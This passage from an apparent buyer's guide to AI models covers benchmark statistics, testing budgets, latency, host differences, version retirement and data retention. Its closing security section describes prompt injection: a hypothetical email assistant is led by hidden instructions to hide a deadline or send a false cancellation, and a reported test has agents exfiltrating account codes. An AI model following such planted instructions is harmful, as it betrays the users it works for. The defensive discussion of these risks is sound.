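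| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 6 of 6 | 12.0 points |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 33 | 2 of 2 | 18.2 points |

The last column is calculated from the number of tasks. If one agent solves five tasks that another fails, and fails none that the other solves, the difference just misses statistical significance. The smallest detectable gap is therefore six tasks, or 6/*n* of a benchmark with *n* tasks. On AssistantBench, this is larger than the gap between the best and worst agents.

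On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the most accurate run cost $170.78 for the 48 tasks. Another run cost $34.16 and solved seven fewer tasks, a gap of 14.6 points, but the agents' results differed on enough other tasks that the statistical test didn't detect a difference in accuracy. This doesn't show that the two are equally accurate, and only 4.8% of all pairs on this benchmark could be shown to score within ten points of each other.

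The leader cost five times as much as the cheaper agent, a difference of $136.62, and solved seven more tasks, so each extra repair cost $19.52. If that gap is real, the repair formula makes the leader cheaper overall for any company whose programmers, at the average US wage, need more than 35 minutes to fix a bug that the agent couldn't. If the true gap is only three points, each extra repair costs about $95. The company would have to test both agents on more of its own bugs to know which figure applies.

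The published costs were sometimes wrong too. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated them from the token logs at one standard set of prices. The median ratio of published to recalculated cost was 1.00 across 333 runs, but one run in twenty was off by a factor of five or more. In the worst case, HAL had published $489.29 for a run recalculated at $41.76. Judging from the logs, the software appears to have counted cached tokens twice. Sixteen runs with o3 looked five times too expensive because HAL had used the price from before OpenAI's cut. The recalculated costs still leave out hosting, outside tools and the time people spend reviewing the work.

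### How to spend a testing budget

Testing agents is expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that a single run of HAL's 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified cost a median of $163. The cost per task ranged from $0.08 to $32 across agents.

Running all 34 agents on all 48 tasks costs about $5,400 at Srinivasan and Menzies's standard prices. They used the old records to simulate buyers who could afford only some of those runs. Each buyer paid to see some results, then picked the agent that looked most accurate within a limit on running costs. The researchers counted a pick as good if the agent was within the limit and its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the best affordable agent.

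The cheapest method was successive halving, which works like a knockout tournament:

1. Give every candidate the same amount of money and run it on tasks until the money is spent.
2. Drop the half with the lower success rates.
3. Repeat with the remaining candidates until the budget runs out.

| Way of spending the budget on SWE-bench | Spending needed for 80% good picks |
|---|---|
| Successive halving | $354 |
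| Favouring agents that look accurate and cheap so far | $379 |
| Favouring tasks of medium difficulty | $655 |
| Running every agent on random tasks | $756 |
| Learning from features such as the model's maker and price | $942 |

Successive halving needed about 6.6% of the full cost on SWE-bench. It was the cheapest method on six of the seven benchmarks and tied for cheapest on the seventh. But these simulations assumed that the buyer knew in advance what each attempt would cost. Without that knowledge, successive halving was the cheapest on only four.

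"Good" is also a lenient standard when agents' scores on a benchmark are too close to distinguish them. On SciCode, every affordable agent counted as a good pick. With a quarter of the full SWE-bench budget, successive halving found the top-scoring affordable agent only 60.5% of the time, though its picks were on average 1.4 points less accurate than that agent. Equal spending also means that expensive agents are tested on fewer tasks, so successive halving can drop a good one based on very little evidence.

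A company with four candidate agents could run each on ten tasks, drop the worst two and run the others on 20 more. This will eliminate weak agents but won't show which of two good ones is better, because 30 tasks are too few to detect a gap smaller than 20 points.

The choice of tasks affects the cost estimate. Ndzomga recommends using only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, which cuts the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and largely preserves the ranking. However, Srinivasan and Menzies found that the hardest SWE-bench tasks cost $4.38 per attempt, against $2.59 for medium tasks, and that a sample of only medium tasks underestimated the total cost by 20%. Adding a first round of randomly chosen attempts reduced the error to about 3%. A buyer should therefore estimate costs from a random sample of real work, including tasks the model is likely to fail.

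### How long users wait

Time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the reply. Output speed is the number of tokens per second after that. The total wait is roughly:

time to first token + number of output tokens / output speed

Suppose a model starts generating text after one second and writes 100 tokens per second. A 300-token answer takes four seconds. If the model first writes 5,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, the same answer takes 54 seconds, and the user sees none of it for the first 51.

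Artificial Analysis' *LLM Performance Leaderboard* reports the time to first token, but that token can be a reasoning token if the model shares its reasoning. For a chatbot, the time to the first token of the answer is a better guide, and Artificial Analysis also reports that.

Tail latency is the time taken by the slowest requests. Testers often report the 95th percentile, the time that one request in 20 exceeds. A customer-service system that handles 10,000 requests a day will keep 500 people waiting longer than that, and some of them will call again or give up.

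The slowest requests matter even more for agents, because a task can't finish until every step has finished. A delay that is rare among single requests can affect most tasks when each task makes many calls. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 28 calls per task in Sun and colleagues' high-effort runs. With that many calls, if delays are independent, a task has a 76% chance (1 − 0.95²⁸) of including at least one of the slowest 5% of calls.

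Long reasoning widens the gap between typical calls and the slowest, most expensive ones. In Moon's test, Fable 5's 95th-percentile call cost seven times as much as its median call. Most of that cost comes from output tokens, which take time to generate, so response times probably had a similar spread.

The time users spend waiting can cost more than the model itself. Sun and colleagues valued that time at the average US wage and added it to the model's bill. For GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench, waiting made up over 80% of the total cost. Starting at low effort and retrying only after failures cut the model's bill by 4.8% and the total cost by 19.5%. These figures apply to a programmer who sits and watches the agent, but waiting costs close to nothing when a job runs overnight.

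### How a time limit reverses the choice

The paper by Patel and colleagues on industrial maintenance agents reports a direct trade-off between time and accuracy. A student team compared two ways for a model to use technical documents. In single-pass retrieval, the model receives the best matches from one search and then answers. In the multi-step method, the model can search repeatedly and follow up on what it finds.

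| Method | Model | Accuracy | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass retrieval | Llama 4 Maverick | 50–68% | 9–20 seconds |
| Multi-step search | Llama 4 Maverick | about 90% | 114–146 seconds |
| Multi-step search | Granite 3 8B | 60% | 91 seconds |

An engineer planning next month's maintenance can wait three minutes and should use the multi-step method with Llama. A technician who needs an answer within 30 seconds should use single-pass retrieval, because the multi-step method doesn't finish in time and so its accuracy within the limit is zero. The smaller Granite model could also finish within 100 seconds, but it is no more accurate than single-pass retrieval and takes at least four times as long.

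The multi-step method also used 4.5 to 10 times as many tokens. The students suggest training a classifier to identify the questions that need it, which would limit the extra cost and delay to the harder ones.

The evidence is thin because the comparison comes from an unpublished course project and used only ten scenarios. With ten pass-or-fail tasks, accuracy would have to differ by 60 points for a statistical test to detect a difference. The difference in speed is large enough to be more convincing than the difference in accuracy.

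Other student projects in the same collection show smaller trade-offs. Turning on reasoning for the planning model raised the average time from 15.1 to 18.3 seconds and clarity scores from 61% to 92%, but the agent was no better at retrieving the right data. A company that needs readable reports might accept the extra three seconds, but one that feeds the data straight into another program would gain nothing from them.

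Speeding up the surrounding software can also introduce errors. One team stored old answers and reused them for similar questions, which made those replies about 30 times faster. But a quarter of the matches were wrong, mostly because the two similar questions referred to different machines. Another team found that starting the agent's tools added five to six seconds to each call, a delay that a faster model would not have removed.

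### What public price and speed figures leave out

Public sites now provide much more useful information about cost. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis began reporting the cost, time and number of tokens per task for every model on its Intelligence Index, along with the effect of cached input. Vals AI, which also tests models, publishes cost per task and response times too, according to *llm benchmarks*, a personal site that combines such figures into a single index.

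Figures like these show reversals that price lists hide. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long business projects, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a cost of $17.79 per task for Opus 5 and $22.30 for Fable 5. Opus 5 was also rated 146 points higher, so Fable 5 was off the cost-performance frontier for that kind of work.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the cost per task is an average over the index's own tests, weighted as in the index. A firm that summarises short emails will pay far less, and the order of the models may change, because a model that does more reasoning than others on research physics may do hardly any extra on an email. The figure also covers only the provider's token charges. It leaves out the cost of checking and repair, which decided the choice between models A and B and depends on the buyer's staff.

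Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* describes repeated speed measurements of each endpoint, which matter because hosts can run the same model at different speeds. The headline figures are averages of medians over the past five days, and medians don't show how slow the slowest requests are. An endpoint that always answers in two seconds has the same median as one that takes two seconds for nine requests in ten and a minute for the tenth.

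Artificial Analysis also tests how a system handles many requests at once, but it reports those response times as medians too. Kapoor and colleagues collected response times for HAL but left them out of their comparison because running so many tests at once may have caused delays that ordinary users would not see.

A buyer can measure cost and response time in a trial by logging the tokens, total time and outcome of every request. The trial should include the busiest hour of the day and run long enough to record enough slow requests. With 100 requests, only about five are slower than the 95th percentile, so an estimate of that percentile is rough. A thousand requests give about 50, which is enough to see whether the slow ones would exceed the company's time limit.

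## Differences between the tested model and the deployed service

The same model can behave differently on different hosts, so a company should run its trial on the endpoint it intends to use. Each host of an open model decides how precisely to store the weights, how much text to accept, how to handle calls to other software and which default settings to apply. Developers of closed models make the same decisions privately and can change them later.

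### One model at 19 endpoints

*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) measured 78 endpoints, 19 of which serve gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The table shows the range across those 19.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, a composite of nine benchmarks | 73.8 | 78.6 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 41.5% | 51.0% |
| HumanEval+ (short programming problems) | 80.5% | 86.2% |
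| Longest text handled reliably, in tokens | 90,000 | 130,000 |
| Output speed, in tokens per second | 248 | 2,988 |
| Time to first token, 99th percentile | 0.42 s | 1.20 s |
| Price per million tokens | $0.20 | $0.65 |

The quality composite varied by 4.8 points, more than the gap between many adjacent models on a leaderboard. Tail latency varied by a factor of 2.9. AIME scores varied by 9.5 points according to the paper's results, although its abstract gives 12.5. AIME has only 30 problems, so this difference is about three problems.

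Much of the difference in quality was associated with quantization, which means storing a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory and money. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number only 16, so the host has to round every weight. Each rounding error is small, but the errors are more likely to change the answer in a long calculation.

Six of the 19 endpoints used 8-bit weights and scored, on average, 5.5 points lower than the 16-bit endpoints on MATH-500 and 9.0 points lower on AIME. The AIME gap is nearly as large as the full range across all 19 endpoints, so it is probably not just chance. The cause is less certain, because OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B with most of its weights already in a 4-bit format, and a 16-bit copy holds no more information than the original. The 8-bit hosts may have lost accuracy when they converted the weights again, or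 in some other part of their software.

Quick MMLU-style tests showed no gap between the two groups. A host could therefore truthfully report no loss on a general exam even though its service is worse at mathematics and code.

To detect changes that hosts don't disclose, Gao and colleagues send 1,024 fixed prompts to each endpoint and record the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. They compare these with the probabilities from a reference endpoint:

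fidelity = 100 × (1 − D / Z)

*D* measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ, and *Z* is a constant that sets the scale. The 8-bit endpoints averaged 92.1 and the 16-bit ones 99.7. A low score shows that something has changed, but a buyer still needs to test whether the change matters for its own work.

The paper also reports that the energy used per correct answer varied by a factor of 6.2. The researchers calculated this from the hardware's rated power and assumptions about how hosts use it, because they could not measure energy use inside the data centres. Their worked example gives about 670 joules for an endpoint that the results table lists at 6.2, and they attribute the difference to an adjustment they don't describe. These energy figures are not a sound basis for choosing a host.

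### Limits that a model's name doesn't show

Some differences between hosts decide whether a task can run at all. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) tested the same open model, Qwen3.6-27B, with 8-bit weights at three hosts, on 128 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, charts and databases. The model scored 26 out of 100 at the first host, 62 at the second and 68 at the third.

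The researchers later found that the first host accepted only four images per request, while some of their tasks needed 13. The second host advertised answers of up to 262,144 tokens but cut them off at 32,768. The third had neither problem. The researchers ran the test only once on each host, so the difference between 62 and 68 could be chance, but 26 is far below both. An insurer that sends a dozen photographs with each claim could reject a suitable model because it tested the model on the wrong host.

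The format of an answer can matter as much as its content. Business software often needs an answer in JSON, a strict layout for data, with no other text around it. On 17 of the 18 tool-use tasks, the GLM-5.2 system gave valid JSON but put ordinary sentences around it. The test counted these answers as failures, and the system scored 5 out of 100 on the tool-use tasks. Stenstrom and colleagues acknowledge that less strict software could have read most of these answers. A company whose software can extract the JSON might therefore get much better results from the same service.

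Default instructions also differ. The French government's voting site at first ran open models with no system prompt, while closed models usually came with their developers' instructions. Termignon and colleagues think this may have put the open models at a disadvantage. One of them, Chocolatine, needed a custom system prompt to perform comparably. A buyer who picks a model from a ranking but doesn't use the same instructions may get different behaviour.

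### Prices and speeds across hosts

Price is a poor guide to these differences. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied hosts of open models in the last three months of 2025. For popular models, most hosts charged within 5% of the developer's official price, but their speeds varied widely, and the developer's own endpoint wasn't always the fastest.

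Some hosts handled over a million requests and were slow on fewer than 0.3% of them, while others were slow on nearly 5% with less traffic. The researchers didn't publish the time limit for a "slow" response, so the figures show that hosts differ, but a buyer can't use them to predict a delay. Several models also got faster between their first week on offer and the end of the study, so an old speed test may be wrong in either direction.

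The researchers estimated what customers could gain by sending each request to the most suitable host. For about 1.5 million requests to Qwen3-32B, the estimated bill was 4,577 yuan, 38% less than the 7,355 yuan at the official price. For DeepSeek-V3.2, average output speed rose by about 90%. Several of the researchers work for the company behind AI Ping, the service that supplied the data, and they disclose this as a potential conflict of interest. They didn't check whether the answers were equally good, so a cheaper host would count as a pure saving even if it stored the weights in fewer bits, which might make its answers worse.

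### Fitting a model to hardware and software

A company can avoid differences between hosts by running an open model on its own machines. The first thing to check is memory, since all the weights normally have to fit in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model:

memory for weights in gigabytes = weights in billions × bits per weight / 8

| Precision | Memory for 120 billion weights | 80 GB GPUs needed for the weights alone |
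|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 240 GB | 3, completely full |
| 8 bits | 120 GB | 2 |
| 4 bits | 60 GB | 1 |

The model also needs working memory for every conversation in progress, and this grows with the length of the text. Suppose it needs 0.1 MB per token. If 50 employees each ask about a 20,000-token document at the same time, the working memory comes to 100 GB, more than the 4-bit weights. The single GPU in the last row would have room for only about ten of these conversations, a limit that a test by one person would not reveal.

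If a server suitable for running the model costs $4 an hour, the company pays about $2,900 a month whether or not anyone uses it. For the same amount, it could buy about 7.3 billion tokens from a hosted service at $0.40 per million, a price within the range for gpt-oss-120B. To match that price, the server would have to process almost 2,800 tokens per second, day and night, and the company would still have to pay someone to maintain it. Most companies with moderate traffic will therefore need a reason other than price to run their own model, such as control over data or over the version in use.

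A company that chooses a hosted service should check which cloud regions offer the model, because a distant data centre adds delay and the law may limit where data can go. Gao and colleagues base their main results on requests from the eastern United States, so a company in Singapore should look at their separate regional figures.

Software compatibility can shorten the list of hosts further. Many hosts copy the request format of OpenAI or Anthropic so that customers can switch without rewriting their programs. Of the 18 hosts Li and colleagues tested, an average of 12.2 supported OpenAI's format for a given model, but only 3.6 supported Anthropic's. A company whose software uses Anthropic's format may have few alternatives when its host fails.

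When a request failed, some hosts also returned the code for success with an error message or an empty reply. A program that checks only the code would record the request as complete, and a customer's order could be lost without anyone noticing. A trial should therefore include requests that are bound to fail, such as one containing a document that is too long.

The last check is the licence, because published weights can come with restrictions on what a business may do with the model or its answers. For example, Termignon and colleagues release their site's conversations as open data, but the answers from closed models and some open ones may be used only for analysis and evaluation, not for training another model. A company that plans to train a small, cheap model on a large model's answers needs permission. Hosts also add their own terms. The third host in the Qwen3.6-27B comparison prohibits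 benchmarking, so Stenstrom and colleagues withheld its name, and buyers cannot look up which host did best.

### Version names and retirement dates

The provider of a hosted service decides how long a model version stays available, while a company that runs its own copy can keep the same version for as long as it likes.

Some model names refer to a fixed version and often include a date, such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101. Others switch to a new model when the provider releases one. According to Google's release notes, gemini-flash-latest switched to Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Google Cloud's *model versions* also lists names that look fixed but change. For example, gemini-2.0-flash was updated automatically, while gemini-2.0-flash-001 was the fixed version.

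The main providers treat old versions differently:

| Provider | Notice before retirement | What happens to requests afterwards | Recent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months, or three for specialised models; previews may get about two weeks | They fail | GPT-5, announced 11 June 2026, ends 11 December |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | They fail | Claude Opus 4.5, announced 23 November 2026, ends 22 January 2027 |
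| Google (Gemini API) | Varies by model | Some fail, others go to a newer model | Gemini 3.7 Flash, replaced 8 October 2026, eight weeks after its release |

These minimums allow exceptions. OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 October 2026 with only three months' notice, and gives no reason for the shorter period. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* also lists the earliest retirement dates for current models, which are more useful for planning. For Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, that date is 9 November 2027.

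A buyer who chooses a model from a leaderboard may soon be served a different one. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released on 13 October 2026, leads AutomationBench-AA, the test of business workflows in the Artificial Analysis index. Google will send all requests for Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements. Carbon costs the same per token but may use more tokens on complex tasks, which can increase the bill and the response time.

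Rerouting requests to another model keeps an application running, which suits a chatbot that can tolerate small changes. A failed request is safer for software that approves refunds, because the failure alerts the company before an untested model makes any decisions.

The same model can also have different retirement dates on different platforms. Anthropic warns that Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude set their own schedules. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer asked why one Google platform listed no shutdown date for the model while another listed 20 October 2026. A buyer should get the date for the platform named in its contract.

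When OpenAI retires a model, it also retires the versions that customers have trained from it. A company with a customised GPT-4.1 will lose it on 14 January 2027, eight days after OpenAI's self-serve platform stops accepting new training jobs from existing customers.

### What an upgrade can break

A newer version usually scores higher on average, but it can do worse on particular tasks. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 benchmark questions 50 times each. They changed only the model's name in the request, as a company would in a simple upgrade. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant.

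| Upgrade and test | Change in average score | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5, mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5, following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, general knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

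Upgrading to GPT-5.5 raised the average instruction-following score by 1.9 points but made results reliably worse on 25 of the 300 prompts. If a company's main workflow resembled one of those 25, the upgrade could make its service worse despite the higher average. The researchers chose benchmarks on which the models sometimes fail, so an upgrade would probably change fewer results on easy tasks.

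Almost all of the drop after the move to GPT-5.6 Sol came from formatting differences. When the checker ignored small differences in layout, the score fell by 0.04 points instead of 3.9. A person reading the answers might not notice any difference, but a program that expects an exact layout would fail more often.

The prompt affects how much an upgrade breaks. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studies models that judge whether search results are relevant. For nearly all model families, changing the model made far more previously correct judgements wrong under one standard prompt than under another. Going back to the old version could also make more correct judgements wrong than the upgrade had, so a company that has adapted to the new model can't assume that it can safely switch back.

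*Prompt Migration* (2025), a case study of a business search application, quotes a warning in OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1 that prompts written for other models might not work immediately. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and guessed less about what the user had left unsaid. The application's developers had to add new prompts and build a set of tests for future upgrades.

Nobody has found a dependable way to identify the tasks most likely to get worse, so a team can't reliably save money by testing only those. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compares several possible warning signs, such as the new model's confidence in its answer, and finds that the best one depends on the task and the upgrade.

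### The cost of moving to a new version

Many software projects replace a model only after it has been shut down. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) searched public code on GitHub for changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date, with a median delay of 39 days.

That doesn't mean 82% of the applications broke. Of the late changes that people checked by hand, 40% repaired software in use, and 45% didn't mention a fault. Kim's search terms also included "shutdown" and "model_not_found", which would find emergency repairs more easily than routine upgrades. Companies with paying customers may also be better prepared than the average public project.

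Longer notice seems to help developers switch on time, but the evidence depends heavily on one case. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a set of tools for building assistants, about 13% of the changes came late. When Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice for its models, 89% came late. But one OpenAI model with six months' notice still had 97% late changes. Leaving the Assistants API also required developers to rewrite code, which may have made them plan ahead.

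In about 8% of the genuine replacements, the software hid the error from its users. One application that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. An alert for failed requests, or for an unusual run of identical answers, would catch such failures sooner.

How much code a company has to change depends on what it has built. Applications that only send prompts needed a median of six new lines, agents needed 63, and applications with customised models needed 693. Only 8% of the projects that named a replacement moved to another provider, so a company may keep its first provider much longer than its first model.

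Testing a new model version can cost more than changing the code to use it. Suppose a company runs each of 200 test tasks five times, at $0.10 a run. The 1,000 runs cost $100. If employees take two minutes to check each output, that adds 33 hours, or about $1,100 at the average US wage. A company that uses four models and replaces each once a year would spend nearly $5,000 a year on testing, not including any work to fix prompts. Automatic checks would save much of that money.

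Running each task only once would be cheaper but would miss many problems. If a task's success rate falls from 90% to 50%, one run on each version has only a 45% chance (0.9 × 0.5) of showing a pass followed by a failure. Xu and Wu cite an earlier study of small open models in which single runs missed 42% of the questions whose results had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those whose results hadn't.

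These costs may explain why old versions stay in use. Li and colleagues found that customers kept sending requests to Qwen2.5-72B after newer Qwen models came out. A company that has tested a model thoroughly may reasonably prefer it to one with a slightly higher benchmark score.

### Ranking models or ranking services

Leaderboards could rank services instead of models if services are what customers buy. Stenstrom and colleagues propose that every score identify the model, host, precision, reasoning effort, limits, tools, output format and test harness. All 18 benchmarks they reviewed reported scores under the model's name. They know of no proven case in which a host's limit was mistaken for the model's in a published benchmark, but leaderboards don't keep the records needed to find one.

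Patel and colleagues similarly propose that leaderboards state how each agent plans its work, searches for information and checks its results. They cite an experiment with 2,420 runs in which changing how the software organised its steps raised the success rate from 43.2% to 55.5%.

Whole-service rankings also count failures customers would experience. In the IB² test, Kimi K3 lost seven answers to connection faults at its host and ranked eighth of eleven systems with those failures included. It rose to sixth when the researchers repeated the seven requests and counted the new answers. The first ranking is more useful to a customer of that host, and the second to someone who plans to use a different host.

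Public leaderboards can favor closed systems. The company behind a closed service can add web search, repeat failed attempts or send hard questions to a stronger model without outsiders seeing it. An open model tested without such help may lose to that whole product, even if a buyer could add the same tools to the open model. Termignon and colleagues try to leave out closed models that use tools or the internet, but say they can't be certain what happens behind the interface.

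A buyer who wants a finished service benefits from hidden help from outside the model if the provider keeps it in the deployed service. But the provider can withdraw that help after the test or give ordinary customers something cheaper. A company that plans to build its own system around an open model has a stronger complaint, because the ranking doesn't show how much of the winner's lead came from the model itself.

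Ranking models alone can't account for differences between the tested model and the deployed service. Testers can run an open model at a chosen precision on their own machines, but they can only test a closed model through its developer's service. A fair leaderboard could score open models on both a standard setup and each commercial endpoint, and label closed models as complete services.

No single ranking of services would suit everyone. When Gao and colleagues ranked 78 endpoints for ordinary chat and for answering questions from long documents, only three endpoints were in the top ten for both. Answering questions from long documents involves far more input than output, so the price of input matters more.

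Buyers can detect hidden changes by running a few dozen private tasks on the live service every week. A sudden shift in success rate, answer length or response time is a reason to ask the provider what has changed, even if the model's name is the same.

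## Privacy and security

Private test tasks often contain customers' names, medical notes or unpublished accounts, so even a trial can send confidential material to an outside company. A buyer therefore has to decide which services may receive its data before it compares models on quality, because the law or a client's contract may rule out a service however high its model's benchmark scores are.

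The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to have a contract with any firm that processes personal data on its behalf, and limits transfers of that data outside the European Economic Area. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA requires a hospital to sign an agreement with an outside firm before that firm handles patient records for it.

Conditions like these can rule out the strongest model available. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, the most powerful model it had made widely available. The next day, Babu of Reuters cited a report in The Verge that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of the model. Microsoft's lawyers were still examining Anthropic's new rules on keeping customers' data.

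### What happens to a prompt

A hosted service receives the prompt at a data centre, runs the model on it, and may keep a copy. OpenAI's *Your data* sets out the current terms for companies that call its models from their own software. The table compares the default with three alternatives.

| Step | OpenAI's default | Zero data retention | European regional hosting | Open model in-house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
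| Transfer | OpenAI may process the prompt in any region | No change | Processing takes place in Europe | The prompt stays on the company's machines |
| Logs for detecting abuse | OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days | Logs leave out prompts and answers | Available only with special retention terms | The company decides |
| Saved conversations and files | Depends on the feature | Some features still save them | Storage is in Europe | The company decides |
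| Human review | OpenAI's staff may review logged content | None, except for images flagged as possible child abuse | Depends on the retention terms | Only the company's own staff |
| Training | Only if the customer opts in | No change | No change | The developer receives nothing |

Under zero data retention, the provider doesn't keep prompts or answers after it has processed a request. OpenAI has to approve each customer for this, and it covers only some features. Ordinary text requests qualify, but uploaded files and searchable document collections do not. OpenAI keeps such a collection until 30 days after the customer deletes it, and indefinitely if the customer never does. A law firm with zero data retention could therefore still leave thousands of contracts on OpenAI's servers if its assistant stores them in a searchable collection.

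A model's tools can also send data elsewhere. If a model calls another company's software, that company's retention policy applies to the data it receives. OpenAI's HIPAA agreement doesn't cover live web search, so a hospital with a signed agreement could still break its own rules by leaving web search on.

Regional hosting can mean storing data in a region, or processing prompts there as well. OpenAI offers to store data in ten regions but processes prompts locally in only three: the United States, Europe and, for a few models, the United Arab Emirates. A British hospital that selects the United Kingdom gets local storage, but OpenAI may still process its prompts abroad. Regional hosting adds 10% to the price of newer models and doesn't cover account details or usage statistics.

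The terms also depend on who sells the model. Microsoft warns that the developers of some optional models in its online services may store prompts under their own terms and process them outside the customer's region. A company that has approved Microsoft as a supplier may therefore need to approve the model's developer too.

A company that can afford the hardware can run an open model in-house, so that no model provider handles its data. The company then has to protect the logs itself. If it rents the machines from a cloud provider, it still needs suitable terms with that provider.

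### When retention rules change

Anthropic changed its terms for its strongest models on 9 June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company now keeps prompts and answers from these models for 30 days on every platform, even for customers who had zero data retention. Nobody at Anthropic can read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers may when automated checks flag something. According to Reuters, Anthropic can keep content for up to two years if those checks flag it as breaking its usage policy.

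Anthropic's reason for retaining data is that some attacks show up only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden question. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that some misuse involves login details stolen from business customers and is hard to detect without records of past traffic. A company that insists on zero retention may therefore lose some protection against thieves using its account.

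The change made no difference to customers who already accepted retention, but many in regulated industries found the new models difficult to use. In August, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep zero retention available for its most capable models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, an automated system that looks for misuse across related requests while the customer keeps the content, or the only keys to it. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's 30-day rule.

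The two companies' terms are now closer than that headline suggests. OpenAI may withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model, with written notice. Anthropic is introducing a similar system, in which customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Until it is ready, eligible customers can have zero retention with the Fable models, but only for internal business applications, and Anthropic may withdraw the offer. A bank could therefore qualify for zero retention on a tool for its staff but not on a chatbot for its customers.

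Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models subject to the 30-day rule. Claude Opus 5.5, which led the Artificial Analysis index at launch, is not on the list, so a company that already has zero retention with Anthropic can use it under its existing terms. A buyer with strict data rules should keep an approved alternative like this one ready, because the provider's next model may come with different conditions.

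A court can override a provider's promise to delete data. In 2025, during a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve output that it would normally have deleted. The order covered most ChatGPT plans and every API customer without a zero-retention agreement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts retaining all ChatGPT user data*. Companies that had relied on deletion after 30 days had no say in this. OpenAI's obligation ended on 26 September 2025, according to its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), but the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required it to keep the data it had already preserved.

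A provider's terms can also affect whether a conversation counts as confidential in court. HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026) describes a February ruling on about 31 documents that recorded a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude. The defendant argued that attorney-client privilege protected them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era*, the judge disagreed on three grounds, one of which was that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on the chats and disclose them to government authorities.

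According to a commentary in Lawfare, the judge gave the privacy policy too much weight, since courts already let lawyers keep privileged documents in cloud storage under certain conditions. Other courts may agree. Until they do, a company has good reason to stop employees from pasting legal questions into personal accounts, which aren't covered by the terms it negotiated for its business service.

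### Why security depends on the whole system

Running a model in-house keeps data away from the provider, but the model may still be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads to try to make it follow them. The attacker can do this without access to the company's computers if the model reads incoming email, web pages or shared documents.

Suppose an assistant sorts a manager's email, and a marketing message contains hidden instructions to conceal another message about a contract deadline. If the assistant can only write summaries, it may leave the deadline out, but the original message stays unread in the inbox. If it can also change the inbox, it may mark the message as read, and the manager could miss the deadline. If it can also send email, it might tell the other company that the deal is cancelled.

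A more capable model can do more damage if an attacker misleads it. It could find a contract and write a convincing cancellation, where a weaker model might fail to find the right message or write a reply that nobody would believe. The same abilities make the stronger model more useful in ordinary work, so companies tend to give it more access.

Security therefore depends on the model, its tools, its permissions and the data it can reach. A company could keep the same model and make this assistant safer by requiring the manager to approve every outgoing message. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) recommends limiting what agents can do and keeping untrusted text from controlling which actions they take.

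### Tests of security and capability together

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks covered ability, cost and security. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the comparison.

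The gap in ability was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The gap in security was much larger. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those running leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In one test, DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out the codes that protect user accounts in 37% of cases, compared with 4% for US models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

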